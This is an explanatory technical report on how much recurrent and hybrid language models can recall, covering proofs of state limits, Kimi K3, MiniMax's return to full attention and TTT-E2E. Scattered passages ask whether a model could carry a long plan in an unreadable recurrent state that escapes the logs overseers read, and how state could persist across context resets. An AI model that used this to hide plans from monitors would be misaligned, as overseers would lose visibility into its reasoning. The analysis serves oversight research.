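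The noise from different pairs partly cancels, so the total typically grows with the square root of the number of pairs. Koren and colleagues derive from this that the state has to grow in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. They also prove that no model can improve on this rate. The counting argument gives the same rate, but the shared matrix uses many more bits per fact.

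To measure how much state recall requires, Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single-layer linear-attention models on lists of random key-value pairs and tested them on the value for each key. The models recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and one for every 36 with a vocabulary of 32,768. Adding parameters without enlarging the state made little difference. At these rates, a state of 16,384 numbers would hold between 455 and 512 pairs. If the number needed per pair keeps growing with the logarithm of the vocabulary, the same state would hold about 400 pairs with a vocabulary of 2¹⁷ tokens, less than 3 percent of the ceiling of 15,420. Models trained to copy random tokens did about as well, at one token for every 30 numbers.

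Those models were trained only on recall. Ordinary training on text leaves even more of the state unused. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a transformer and a DeltaNet, a recurrent model that uses the delta rule to correct what its memory returns for a key, on the same 15 billion tokens. The researchers then tested how well each model predicted the tokens in a second copy of a passage. On passages of 2,048 tokens, the transformer got 95.4 percent right and DeltaNet 56 percent. On passages of 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet scored barely above the 50 percent it could get without having seen the passage.

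After further training on copying, the same DeltaNet got 99.8 percent right at 4,096 tokens. Its state had not grown, so it had already been large enough for the task. The extra training cut its accuracy at predicting new text from 49.4 to 22.4 percent. A milder method repeated some sentences in the training text and gave more weight to tokens that distant context helps to predict. Across four recurrent designs, it raised accuracy at extracting facts from documents by an average of 18.5 percentage points and made general language modelling slightly worse.

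Distracting text also impairs recall. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) tested tiny recurrent models. Designs that could recall most of 32 pairs did no better than chance when they had to find one of four pairs after a stretch of irrelevant tokens. Boesch and Wee then varied the distance between the pairs and the question during training, without changing the architecture, and accuracy in the best case rose from 2.1 percent to 100 percent. The method worked in only seven runs out of ten, compared with one in ten without it.

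Large models can fail even when they are told in advance what to look for. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave a name and then a phone book to two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models needed to store only one number, but their accuracy still declined as the phone book grew. Putting a marker word before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

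The marker helped because a gate can use only what lower layers have already computed about the current token. Without the marker, a token's internal representation took nearly ten layers to show clearly that the token belonged to the right entry, and the gates responded several layers later. By then, some of the layers that do most of the storing had already processed the number like any other. When Yarden and colleagues raised the gates by hand for the digits of the right number, accuracy became nearly perfect. The small Mamba models in Jelassi's key-first test were trained on that task, which may be why they did not have this problem.

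### What chain of thought can and cannot recover

A model that starts writing only after it has read a text cannot recover what its state has lost, as with the lookup tables in the previous section. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2025), in *RNNs Are Not Transformers (Yet)*, prove this by splitting the work between two people. Alice runs the model on a long text and sends Bob only the final state. Bob then receives a question about the text and runs the model from that state, letting it write as much reasoning as he likes. Everything the model writes for Bob depends only on the state and the question. If it could answer every question about the text, the state would have to contain the whole text, which is impossible when the state is much smaller.

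The proof covers finding the token at a given position, finding the token that follows a given one, and counting how often a token occurs. A recurrent model whose memory grows more slowly than the text cannot do these tasks on long inputs, however much reasoning it writes out. A transformer of constant size can do them all.

Wen and colleagues also give a task that does not look like recall. The model reads a list of connections between points and decides whether they form a tree, meaning that exactly one path joins any two points. The answer can depend on whether two connections from early in the list lead to the same place, and the model may not see which two matter until the end, so it has to remember nearly the whole list. In experiments with models of up to 2 million parameters, written reasoning helped both Mamba and transformers, but Mamba's accuracy fell quickly as the graphs grew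 from 16 to 64 points.

Two additions close the gap in theory:

- **A search tool:** the model writes a search pattern, and software returns the matching part of the input. The tool has to support flexible patterns (regular expressions), because simply returning the token after a given one is not enough.
- **One attention layer:** a single transformer layer on top of the recurrent ones can look up earlier tokens directly.

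With either addition, a recurrent model that writes out its reasoning can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Eitan, Yehudai and Maron, 2026) proves that, without written intermediate steps, a standard block with one attention layer must grow with the size of the tables to use the result of one lookup in a second.

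Wen and colleagues also tested three models of about 1.3 billion parameters on questions that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They used only questions that every model answered correctly when given only those two paragraphs. As they mixed in up to six other paragraphs, the recurrent model's accuracy fell most, while that of a hybrid with four attention layers fell much less. When the two relevant paragraphs always came last, all three models' accuracy stayed stable, so the difficulty was finding the facts, not the length of the input.

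The search tool resembles the command-line file search that many agents can already use. A recurrent agent could use file search to make up for its poor recall, and each search would leave an entry in its log.

### The impossibility triangle

Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, extends the limit to models that may make some mistakes. The paper defines three properties:

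- **Efficiency:** the computation per token does not grow with the length of the text.
- **Compactness:** the size of the state does not grow with the length of the text.
- **Recall:** the number of facts that the model can retrieve grows in proportion to the length of the text.

According to the theorem, no model can have all three. A model with a state of *b* bits that answers correctly with probability 1 − *ε* can recall at most

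*n* ≤ *b* / ((1 − *ε*) log₂ *V* − 1)

random pairs. The proof compares two quantities of information. The state cannot carry more than *b* bits about the stored values, while each value that the model recalls reliably accounts for at least (1 − *ε*) log₂ *V* − 1 bits. For the state of 262,144 bits and an error rate of 10 percent, the formula gives about 18,300 pairs. This is above the copying ceiling because the formula allows errors and rounds in the model's favour.

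This calculation does not depend on efficiency, so a slow model with a fixed-size state has the same limit. Zhou's example of a compact model with full recall rereads the text from outside storage, which the definition does not count as part of the state. The triangle is therefore mainly a conflict between compactness and recall, which a model can avoid by rereading the text, though this is slow.

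The paper's classification of 52 architectures is its more useful part. Mamba-3 and DeltaNet are compact, so their recall is limited. The same applies to Titans and the early test-time-training layers, which store memory in weights that they update as they process input. Such a memory may use its space better, but it has a fixed number of weights, each with a fixed number of bits. Hybrids with full attention layers have strong recall because they keep a growing cache.

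Zhou's experiments are consistent with the theorem but hardly test it. In texts of 64 tokens, a small transformer recalled 16 pairs, a model with gated linear attention recalled four and Mamba recalled one. By the formula, that Mamba model's limit is 18,724 pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto's linear-attention models recalled about 32 pairs with half as many numbers in the state, so Zhou's Mamba probably failed because of its design or training rather than a lack of space.

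### How the result depends on gating

The comparison depends on how well a model can find the right item in its state, as well as on the state's size. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, studied a prediction task in which each outcome depends on one earlier input, identified by a key. The model has to learn how inputs determine outcomes and pick out the right input from *R* candidates. They added up how much worse each model did than the best possible predictor.

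A state-space model whose gates are plain linear functions of the input fails at this task. At a given depth, its excess error accumulates at a constant rate, however wide the model is. A model can succeed if its gates pass through a sigmoid, which keeps them between 0 and 1, because these gates can switch sharply between keeping an item and replacing it. The model still needs a state that grows almost in proportion to *R*.

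Softmax attention needs a width that grows only with the logarithm of *R*, while linear attention fails at any width. In experiments with 8 to 128 keys, transformers needed a width of 10 to 24 to come close to the best predictor, whereas the width Mamba-2 needed grew rapidly. These widths do not include the cache, where the transformer must still keep all the candidates.

State-space models did better in other versions of the task. When the relevant input was always the same number of steps back, the smallest successful transformer used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest successful Mamba-2. The simplest state-space models also maintained a running estimate from a stream of evidence better than the simplest attention models did. On long streams, linear attention accumulated at least 15 percent more excess error.

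### Gist and verbatim recall

The counting argument limits verbatim recall of arbitrary text, which means reproducing an exact sequence such as a phone number, a line of code or the wording of a clause. People who favour recurrent models can reply that readers seldom need the exact words of what they have read. Storing the gist of a text, meaning what it was about and what followed from it, still takes space, but much less, because many different wordings share the same gist.

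Measurements on ordinary text support the reply. Lindqvist and Orvieto looked for tokens that complete a rare pair of tokens seen earlier in the same text, since a model can predict these well by recalling the first occurrence. These tokens made up 1.7 percent of the total. On all other tokens, the four recurrent designs did almost exactly as well as the transformer. The largest differences between them and the transformer appeared when a rare token came back after the same preceding token, more than 500 tokens later.

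A benchmark of general questions may also make a recurrent model's memory look closer to a transformer's than it is. In one test, the researchers replaced the answer in a document with a different one and checked whether the models gave the new answer. Asked the original question, the transformer did so in 16.4 percent of cases and a recurrent model in 14.4 percent. When the prompt instead ended with the four words that came before the answer in the document, the figures were 73.8 and 60.3 percent.

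To carry a long plan, a model mostly has to retain the gist, which is its aim, its chosen approach, what it has done and what it should avoid. It may also need a few exact items, such as a password or a file name. If the whole plan takes 1,000 tokens to write down, it needs 17,000 bits by the counting argument, or just over 1,000 sixteen-bit numbers. Trained models would need roughly 40 numbers per token with so large a vocabulary, but even those 40,000 numbers would fill only about 4 percent of the state of one Mamba-2 layer in Nemotron 3 Super. The recall limit therefore does not stop a recurrent model from carrying a plan in its state.

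It could fail because the plan is hard to keep intact while hundreds of thousands of other tokens pass through the same state. Current models are poor at this, as the tests with phone books and distracting text show. But in several of these experiments, training removed much of the weakness without enlarging the state, so the weakness is not a dependable safeguard.

Carrying out a plan often also requires exact details, such as the current text of a program. An agent can usually reopen the file, and the log will record this, though the entry may look like ordinary work. Plans with many parts that depend on each other are harder to keep in a state. To check whether a long list of dependencies contains a loop, a model may need every entry, as in the tree problem. If the list is too large for its state, a recurrent model has to search the original or work from notes, which leaves a readable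 record.

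## Kimi K3, MiniMax-M2 and the mixing of recurrent layers with attention

Developers who want the efficiency of a recurrent state without its poor recall usually build a hybrid model that mixes recurrent layers with attention layers. The attention layers keep a cache that grows with the text, so the proof that a fixed-size state has limited recall does not apply to the whole model.

Two Chinese companies have drawn different conclusions about this design at large scale. Moonshot AI tried it in a mid-sized model in October 2025 and used it again in Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026. MiniMax had already built two large hybrids but returned to full attention with M2 in October 2025. The recurrent layers in the two companies' hybrids update their memory differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

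### The delta rule

A plain linear-attention layer stores a value by adding it to its memory. Suppose the memory is a single number and the key is 1. The model stores 3 and later stores 5 under the same key, perhaps because a program has changed a variable from 3 to 5. The memory now contains 3 + 5 = 8, so it returns 8 instead of 5.

The delta rule corrects the memory instead. The layer first looks up the key in the memory and gets 3. It then adds only the difference between the new value and the old one, 5 − 3 = 2, so the memory returns 5.

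In a real layer, the keys and values are lists of numbers and the memory is a matrix *S*. Looking up a key *k* means computing *S*ᵀ*k*, and the delta rule becomes

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *β*ₜ*k*ₜ(*v*ₜ − *S*ₜ₋₁ᵀ*k*ₜ)ᵀ

The layer computes the write strength *β*ₜ, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. At a strength of 1, the new value replaces the old one, and at 0.5, the memory in the example would return 4.

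The same formula follows from treating the memory as a very small model that the layer trains as it reads. The training goal is to return the right value for the current key, with the squared recall error as the loss:

*L*(*S*) = ½‖*S*ᵀ*k* − *v*‖²

The gradient of this loss is *k*(*S*ᵀ*k* − *v*)ᵀ. One step of gradient descent subtracts *β* times the gradient from *S*, which is the delta rule. In the example, the loss is ½(3 − 5)² = 2 and its slope is 3 − 5 = −2, so a step of size 1 moves the memory from 3 to 5.

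*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Moonshot's paper on the design, explains that additive memory is also a form of gradient descent. But the goal of additive memory is to maximize the match between the stored and the new value, which has no upper limit. This goal doesn't determine what to erase, so the memory keeps growing and its contents interfere with each other.

The delta rule reduces interference between keys but doesn't remove it, because it guarantees a correct answer only for the key that the layer has just written at full strength. Suppose a two-dimensional memory stores 3 under the key (1, 0) and then 5 under the overlapping key (0.6, 0.8). With the delta rule, it returns 5 for the second key but 4.92 instead of 3 for the first. An additive memory returns 6.8 and 6, respectively.

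### Forgetting at different rates

Correction alone leaves old material in the memory, because the delta rule erases a value only when a similar key comes up again. Gated DeltaNet therefore multiplies the whole memory by a factor between 0 and 1 before each correction. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which Moonshot introduced in *Kimi Linear*, uses a separate factor for each of the 128 components, or channels, of the key:

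*S*ₜ = (*I* − *β*ₜ*k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ) Diag(*α*ₜ) *S*ₜ₋₁ + *β*ₜ*k*ₜ*v*ₜᵀ

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and Diag(*α*ₜ) multiplies each row of the memory by its own factor. At each token, the layer shrinks the rows by these factors, removes some of what the memory still returns for the new key, and then writes the new value. It computes a separate factor for each row from the current token, so one row can keep its contents through a whole document while another loses its own within a few tokens. To keep half of its contents for a million tokens, a row needs an average factor of about 0.9999993.

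According to codepointer's technical blog post *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, K3 uses a slightly different version in which no factor can fall below about 0.0067, so a single token cannot completely clear a row. This limit lets the software use the fastest matrix hardware on the chip.

Moonshot tested KDA in two-layer models on three tasks, with sequences of 256 to 2,048 tokens. The models had to reverse a random string, return the values for several keys, and keep track of 64 stacks as items were added and removed. KDA was the most accurate on all three tasks and learned the first two considerably faster than Gated DeltaNet, which has only one forgetting rate per head. Mamba-2, which has a forgetting rate but no delta rule, failed on all three. The tests show what the update rule makes possible in small models trained for these tasks, but they don't show how well a large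 language model uses it.

Small changes to such a rule can also make it unstable. A successor, Gated DeltaNet-2, has separate controls for erasing and writing. In *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained it from scratch eight times on sequences of about 64,000 tokens, and three runs crashed. They then replayed the sequence that had caused one crash and blocked all writing after the first 64 tokens. Gated DeltaNet-2's memory kept growing, while KDA's shrank. KDA looks up and erases along the same direction, so erasing cannot enlarge the memory. The training loss, which developers normally watch for trouble, gave little warning of the instability. One Gated DeltaNet-2 run finished normally although a number in its memory had passed 10³⁶.

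### Kimi K3

According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, 69 of K3's 93 layers use KDA and the other 24 use attention. Groups of three KDA layers alternate with single attention layers, and one extra attention layer comes last. The context window is 1,048,576 tokens. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a small part of its network for each token, about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters.

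The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), ranks K3 below two closed models overall, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and above the others that Moonshot tested. Codepointer reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 fourth among 580 models, well ahead of any other model with downloadable weights. A model with recurrence in three quarters of its layers can therefore perform close to the best models of its time.

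One recurrent head in K3 holds a matrix of 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, however long the text is. A standard attention head with keys and values of the same size stores 128 + 128 = 256 numbers for each token. The attention head's cache reaches the size of the recurrent state after 16,384 / 256 = 64 tokens and keeps growing. At the end of K3's window, the cache would be 16,384 times as large as the recurrent state.

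K3's attention layers need much less space than this. They use multi-head latent attention (MLA), a method from DeepSeek that stores one compressed list of numbers per token for all the heads in a layer. By codepointer's calculation, the list has 576 numbers, whereas 96 standard heads would store 24,576. A KDA layer needs less space than an MLA layer only on texts longer than about 2,900 tokens.

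The following table applies codepointer's figures, which assume two bytes per number, to texts of different lengths. The last column is for a version of K3 with MLA in all 93 layers.

| Text length in tokens | K3's recurrent state | K3's attention cache | Cache with attention in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.23 GB | 0.03 GB | 0.11 GB |
| 10,000 | 0.23 GB | 0.28 GB | 1.1 GB |
| 100,000 | 0.23 GB | 2.8 GB | 10.7 GB |
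| 1,048,576 | 0.23 GB | 29 GB | 112 GB |

On short texts, K3 uses more memory than the version with attention in all 93 layers. On long texts it uses just over a quarter as much. The reduction can never exceed a factor of 93/24, or about 3.9, because the memory used by K3's 24 attention layers keeps growing with the text. At the end of the context window, the recurrent state accounts for less than 1 percent of K3's working memory.

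That small share is still about 109 million numbers, far more than the roughly 40,000 needed for a plan of 1,000 tokens. However, nobody has shown that K3 carries plans in its recurrent state.

Besides storing a summary of earlier text, K3's recurrent KDA layers supply information about token order, which its attention layers don't receive directly. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in hybrid language models, attention looks up the earlier text but the linear layers help build the query. If K3 works in the same way, a recurrent state that nobody can read influences which parts of the text the model consults. Recurrent layers may also let a model do more reasoning between written steps.

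### How K3 handles long sessions

K3 depends heavily on text it has written itself. Moonshot trained it with its earlier reasoning left in the context, and a developer's software has to send all of that reasoning back with each new request. In an example on the model card, K3 generates five random numbers in its reasoning and gives the user three of them. When the user asks for the other two, K3 should take them from that reasoning. If the software leaves the reasoning out, the quality of K3's answers may become "highly unstable", according to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026). An overseer with access to the requests can read the same reasoning.

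Moonshot also used summaries when it tested K3 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. K3 scored 91.2 percent when the software shortened the context each time it reached 300,000 tokens, and 90.4 percent with the full million-token window and no shortening. The difference is small, but the full window gave no advantage over summaries in this test.

Recurrence makes it harder to reuse computation between requests. An agent's requests usually repeat the whole session so far, so a server can save the results from one request and process only the new part of the next. With a KV cache, it can reuse all the entries before the first token where two requests differ. A recurrent state combines everything up to one point, so the server needs a copy saved at or before the point where the requests diverge. Moonshot wrote new software for this purpose and reports that its service finds saved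 results for more than 90 percent of the input in coding work. Operators of hybrids therefore have a reason to save copies of the state, and an overseer could keep some of them for inspection.

### What K3.1 Pro changed

Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model keeps all 69 of K3's KDA layers but changes the attention in the other 24, as the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka describes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. In K3, those 24 layers compare each token with all the text before it. In K3.1 Pro, a learned component called an indexer first selects up to 2,048 earlier positions, and the layer attends only to those. DeepSeek also developed this method, which is called DeepSeek Sparse Attention.

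At the end of a full window, 2,048 positions are one in every 512. The indexer can still select the others for the next token, so the change reduces the work of reading the cache without discarding its contents. Exact recall now also depends on the indexer, because the attention layer cannot retrieve a clause from a contract if the indexer has not selected it.

The window is still one million tokens. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training after the initial phase, and reports a rise from 55.95 to 61.2 percent on the company's own test of long coding tasks. Since both the training and the attention changed, these scores can't isolate the effect of sparse attention.

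### Kimi Linear against full attention

There is no version of K3 with attention in every layer to compare it with, so its results cannot show what the recurrent layers gain or lose. *Kimi Linear* reports a much cleaner comparison. Moonshot trained several models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same settings. Each model had 48 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for each token. One had full attention in every layer, and the others were hybrids with three recurrent layers for each attention layer.

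The table gives scores on long-context tests at 128,000 tokens. RULER is a set of artificial tasks, many of which require finding facts in a long text. MRCR tests whether a model can pick out one of several similar passages from a long conversation, and RepoQA tests whether it can find code from a description. The rotary version of Kimi Linear gives its attention layers the usual information about word order.

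| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear, rotary | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 81.3 | 80.5 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| MRCR | 22.6 | 23.9 | 22.0 | 29.6 |
| RepoQA | 63.0 | 63.0 | 66.5 | 68.5 |
| LongBench v2 | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.4 | 35.0 |
| Frames | 60.5 | 58.7 | 59.9 | 58.8 |
| Average of all eight scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 51.8 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear has the best average, and it recalls facts better than the model with full attention. It also scored higher on most short-text tests, including MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, where it scored 51.0 against 47.2. When Moonshot trained both models further on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, Kimi Linear improved faster.

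Contrary to the abstract's claim, Kimi Linear did not beat full attention on every task. Full attention scored higher on LongBench v2 and on Frames, whose questions require facts from several documents. After further training on instructions, it also scored higher on LiveBench and on EvalPlus, a coding test. The other two hybrids had lower long-context averages than full attention, so using three recurrent layers for every attention layer does not guarantee good recall. The long-context results depended on the update rule and on how the model handled word order.

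On long texts, Kimi Linear needs up to 75 percent less cache, because three in four of its layers have no cache that grows with the text. At a million tokens, it generated text up to six times as fast, partly because the smaller cache lets a server handle more texts at once. It processed a prompt of that length 2.9 times as fast. Between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, the two models took about the same time to process a prompt.

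### How many attention layers a hybrid needs

Moonshot chose its ratio of recurrent to attention layers by training 16-layer models with different mixtures and measuring their perplexity on new text. Perplexity was lowest, at 5.65, with three recurrent layers per attention layer. Equal numbers gave 5.66 but required far more computing resources to run. Perplexity was 5.70 at seven to one and 5.82 at fifteen to one. Full attention alone scored 5.77, worse than every mixture except fifteen to one.

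Perplexity is a poor measure of recall. Wang, Zhu and colleagues measured recall separately in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025). They trained 72 models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters, using six kinds of linear attention. Some models had no attention layers, and the rest had between three and 24 linear layers per attention layer. Scores on standard language tests hardly changed with the ratio, but recall improved markedly as the share of attention layers grew.

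Wang and colleagues recommend three to six linear layers per attention layer to get recall close to a transformer's. They also found that the linear design that works best alone does not necessarily make the best hybrid. A recurrent layer may not need the same strengths when attention layers can handle some of the recall.

In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, Bae, Acun and colleagues at Meta (2026) report that hybrids of Mamba and attention beat models with only one kind of layer by up to 2.9 percent in accuracy. The hybrids also found information in long texts more reliably. The tests covered models with up to 3 billion parameters and texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The best balance of quality and speed came from running half-sized attention and Mamba components side by side within some of the layers, instead of alternating whole layers as K3 does.

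Across these studies, a minority of attention layers restores most of the recall that pure recurrent models lack. But nearly all of this evidence comes from small models, and MiniMax's main objection to hybrids is that their weaknesses appear only in large models.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax's first two large language models of 2025, MiniMax-Text-01 and M1, were hybrids with roughly one full-attention layer for every seven linear ones. M2, which followed in October, has full attention in all 62 layers, according to Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*. Users asked why the company had given up a cheaper design, and MiniMax (2025) answered in a blog post, *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

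While MiniMax was developing Text-01, hybrids looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks. At larger scale, they turned out to have "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", which require a model to combine several pieces of information. MiniMax devised a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But the company did not know whether the test would still predict real performance in an even larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses. Checking would have required a lot of computation.

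Hybrid models are plausibly weak at lookups that depend on the result of an earlier lookup, since Eitan, Yehudai and Maron proved a limit for hybrid blocks with one attention layer. But Text-01 and M1 had many attention layers, so the proof does not show what went wrong at MiniMax.

MiniMax also gave practical reasons. Linear attention should become more efficient than full attention after a few thousand tokens, which fits the figure of about 2,900 tokens for K3's memory, but the software was immature. The recurrent state was far more sensitive to rounding than an ordinary cache, and M1 had serious precision problems during reinforcement learning. Servers also still lacked good ways to reuse saved results and to draft several tokens ahead.

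MiniMax also tried to save computation by converting a trained model so that some of its attention covered only recent text. Performance fell noticeably as texts grew longer. The company's explanation is that a model learns early in training which attention heads to use for finding distant information, and later training can hardly change this.

MiniMax wrote in the post that it was still working on efficient attention methods and expected the methods' advantages to grow as texts got longer. The researcher tscholak (2025), whose team builds hybrids, objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* to readers who had taken the post as proof that efficient attention was dead.

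By May 2026, MiniMax wanted to use sparse attention rather than recurrence. Sparse attention, which K3.1 Pro also uses, reads only selected parts of the earlier text. Hugging Face's *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) describes a diagram that MiniMax's head of research and development published that month. It showed a form of sparse attention that processes prompts 9.7 times as fast at a million tokens and generates text 15.6 times as fast. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* connects this method to the M3 series.

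### Why the two companies disagree

MiniMax's hybrids had a simpler memory than K3. Their linear layers used Lightning Attention, which Wang and colleagues class with designs that have one fixed forgetting rate and no delta rule. In the example of the changed variable, such a memory with a rate of 0.9 would return 0.9 × 3 + 5 = 7.7. MiniMax's hybrids also had about half K3's share of attention layers. Their failure is therefore weak evidence against a hybrid with a better update rule and more attention.

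Kimi Linear doesn't settle the question either. It has only 3 billion active parameters, and MiniMax argued that the problem may not show up in small models. Full attention also beat Kimi Linear by less than two points on Frames, which tests the kind of reasoning MiniMax was worried about.

K3 provides better evidence because of its size. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, Moonshot lists a score of 74.7 for K3, 73.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.0 for Claude Fable 5. These models differ in many ways besides attention, and an otherwise identical model with full attention might have scored higher than K3. But K3 probably would not have scored this well if it had a severe general weakness in combining distant facts. MiniMax's findings are still a good reason to test each new hybrid on such tasks instead of relying on general benchmarks.

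### Which developers use hybrids

Several large developers now mix recurrent layers with attention. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models combine Mamba-2 layers with attention, and IBM released hybrid models in its Granite 4.0 family in October 2025. Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, which mixes Gated DeltaNet with attention, in September 2025. The Qwen team has since written software to speed up Gated DeltaNet, and *FlashQLA* (2026) cites the team's August 2026 report on the architecture of Qwen3.8-Next. KDA is also used outside Moonshot, since Raschka lists GLM-5.3-Flash as combining it with attention.

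DeepSeek has concentrated on making attention more efficient. MLA shrinks the cache, and sparse attention reduces how much of it the model reads. Neither method needs a recurrent state, but Moonshot has combined both with recurrence, so a developer can use recurrent layers for most of the network and more efficient attention for the rest.

The shift among developers that publish their designs is therefore towards hybrids rather than purely recurrent models. Much less is known publicly about the leading closed models, because their developers generally do not disclose how many layers of each kind they use.

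### Whether hybrids escape the context window

K3 still has a context limit, which Moonshot sets at about a million tokens. Its recurrent layers could continue indefinitely, but its attention layers need a cache that grows with every token. When an agent's session exceeds the limit, its software has to shorten the text, and the model then usually computes a new recurrent state from the summary. Anything in the old state is lost unless it is also in the summary or in a file, where an overseer can read it.

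An operator could change this by loading a saved copy of the old state along with the shortened text. The recurrent layers would then keep information from before the break that the summary leaves out. The attention layers would have no cache for the missing text, and K3 might work badly unless a developer trained it for this purpose. But the obstacle is training and software rather than storage, since the state takes up only about 230 megabytes.

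Some smaller hybrids can already process text of any length. Samba combines Mamba layers with attention that covers only the most recent tokens, and Google's RecurrentGemma, with up to 9 billion parameters, has a similar design. The recurrent state still carries some of the influence of tokens that the attention layers no longer cover, but these models recall those tokens as weakly as a purely recurrent model does.

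## TTT-E2E, a model that trains on its context as it reads

A transformer whose attention covers only recent tokens can read text of any length, but it must store information from earlier tokens elsewhere. Samba and RecurrentGemma use a recurrent state for this. TTT-E2E, which a team from the Astera Institute, NVIDIA and three Californian universities published in December 2025, uses the model's weights. After about every thousand tokens, the model takes a learning step on what it has just read, which changes its weights slightly.

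### From fast weights to test-time training

Since the 1980s, researchers have studied fast weights, which change while a network is in use, unlike the slow weights it learns in training and then keeps. In 1992, Schmidhuber proposed a network that writes the fast weights of another network as it reads. Linear attention and DeltaNet follow this pattern, and DeltaNet's delta rule is a gradient step on a small memory matrix.

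Dynamic evaluation applies the idea to a whole language model. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues pioneered the method, and Ben Krause and colleagues extended it in 2018. The model predicts a stretch of text, compares its predictions with the actual words, takes a gradient step and moves on. If a novel keeps mentioning a Dr Okafor, the model becomes more likely to predict that name. The method's weakness is that ordinary training optimizes the weights to predict well as they are, not after a few updates.

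Kevin Clark and colleagues addressed this in 2022. They added one layer of fast weights to the end of a transformer and trained its starting values to account for the later updates. Predictions improved, but the model kept full attention, so it needed no less computation on long texts. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, kept much of this approach but replaced full attention with a sliding window and spread the changing weights over several layers.

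### One learning step

TTT-E2E processes a text in batches of about 1,000 tokens and repeats four operations:

1. The model reads a batch. Each token can attend only to the last 8,000 or so tokens.
2. The software compares the model's prediction for each token with the token that actually came next.
3. It changes some of the weights slightly, in the direction that would have made these predictions better.
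4. The model reads the next batch with the new weights.

The measure of error is the ordinary training loss of a language model, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

ℓₜ(*W*) = −log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens; *W*)

The update after batch *i* is one step of gradient descent on the average loss of its *b* tokens:

*W*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₋₁ − *η* · (1/*b*) Σₜ ∇ℓₜ(*W*ᵢ₋₁)

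Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The model takes about 128 steps on a text of 128,000 tokens and never returns to an earlier batch.

The window has to be at least as long as a batch, or the model would lose tokens it had read but not yet learned from. Batches longer than 1,000 tokens made predictions noticeably worse, while shorter ones used the hardware poorly and made training unstable.

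Only a small part of the network changes. A transformer consists of blocks, each with an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes every token separately. TTT-E2E updates the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks (eight of 32 in the largest model). Everything else stays fixed because updating the attention layers as well made training unstable. Each of these blocks also has a second MLP that never changes, so that the updates do not erase what the model learned in training. The team made all the MLPs narrower to keep the total number of parameters the same.

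The number of updated layers determines how much the model can store. In a 24-layer model, updating one or three layers was not enough to keep up with full attention as texts grew longer. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve brought hardly any further gain.

Earlier test-time-training layers each learned on their own to return a value for a key, as a delta-rule memory does. TTT-E2E instead learns from the prediction error at the end of the whole network. In models with 760 million parameters, this change lowered the loss from 2.819 to 2.806, compared with 2.827 for a transformer without updates.

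The model also learns from its own output, taking a learning step on each full batch of tokens it writes before it continues. To test this, Tandon and colleagues had their models continue book passages for 8,000 tokens and used another model, Qwen3-8B, to measure how predictable the continuations were. TTT-E2E's were more predictable than those from full attention, and about 20 samples that the team read seemed reasonable. The team's models had not been trained to follow instructions or reason, so the test gives little evidence about what happens when a model learns from a long chain of thought.

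### The outer training loop

E2E stands for "end-to-end", which refers both to the prediction loss at the end of the network and to how the team trains the starting weights *W*₀. During training, the software treats each text as if a user had just submitted it. It runs all the learning steps, which form the inner loop, and records the loss on each batch before the model learns from that batch. The outer loop then adjusts *W*₀ to reduce the average of these losses over many texts.

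A model with a single weight *w* shows why this changes the result. Suppose its loss is (*w* − 1)² on one kind of document and ½(*w* + 1)² on another. If the weight can never change, the best compromise is *w* = 1/3. Suppose instead that the model takes one learning step of size 0.5 before its loss is measured. On the first kind of document, the step takes any starting weight exactly to 1, where the loss is zero. On the second kind, it covers only half the distance to −1. The best starting weight is therefore −1, which suits the documents that the model adapts to slowly. A model that never updates would do poorly with this weight, with a loss of 4 on the first kind of document. In TTT-E2E, the average also includes the first batch, which the model reads before any update, so *W*₀ must also work reasonably well without updates.

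Adjusting *W*₀ requires calculating how a change in the starting weights would affect every later learning step. Each step already contains a gradient, so the outer loop needs gradients of gradients, which are slow to compute.

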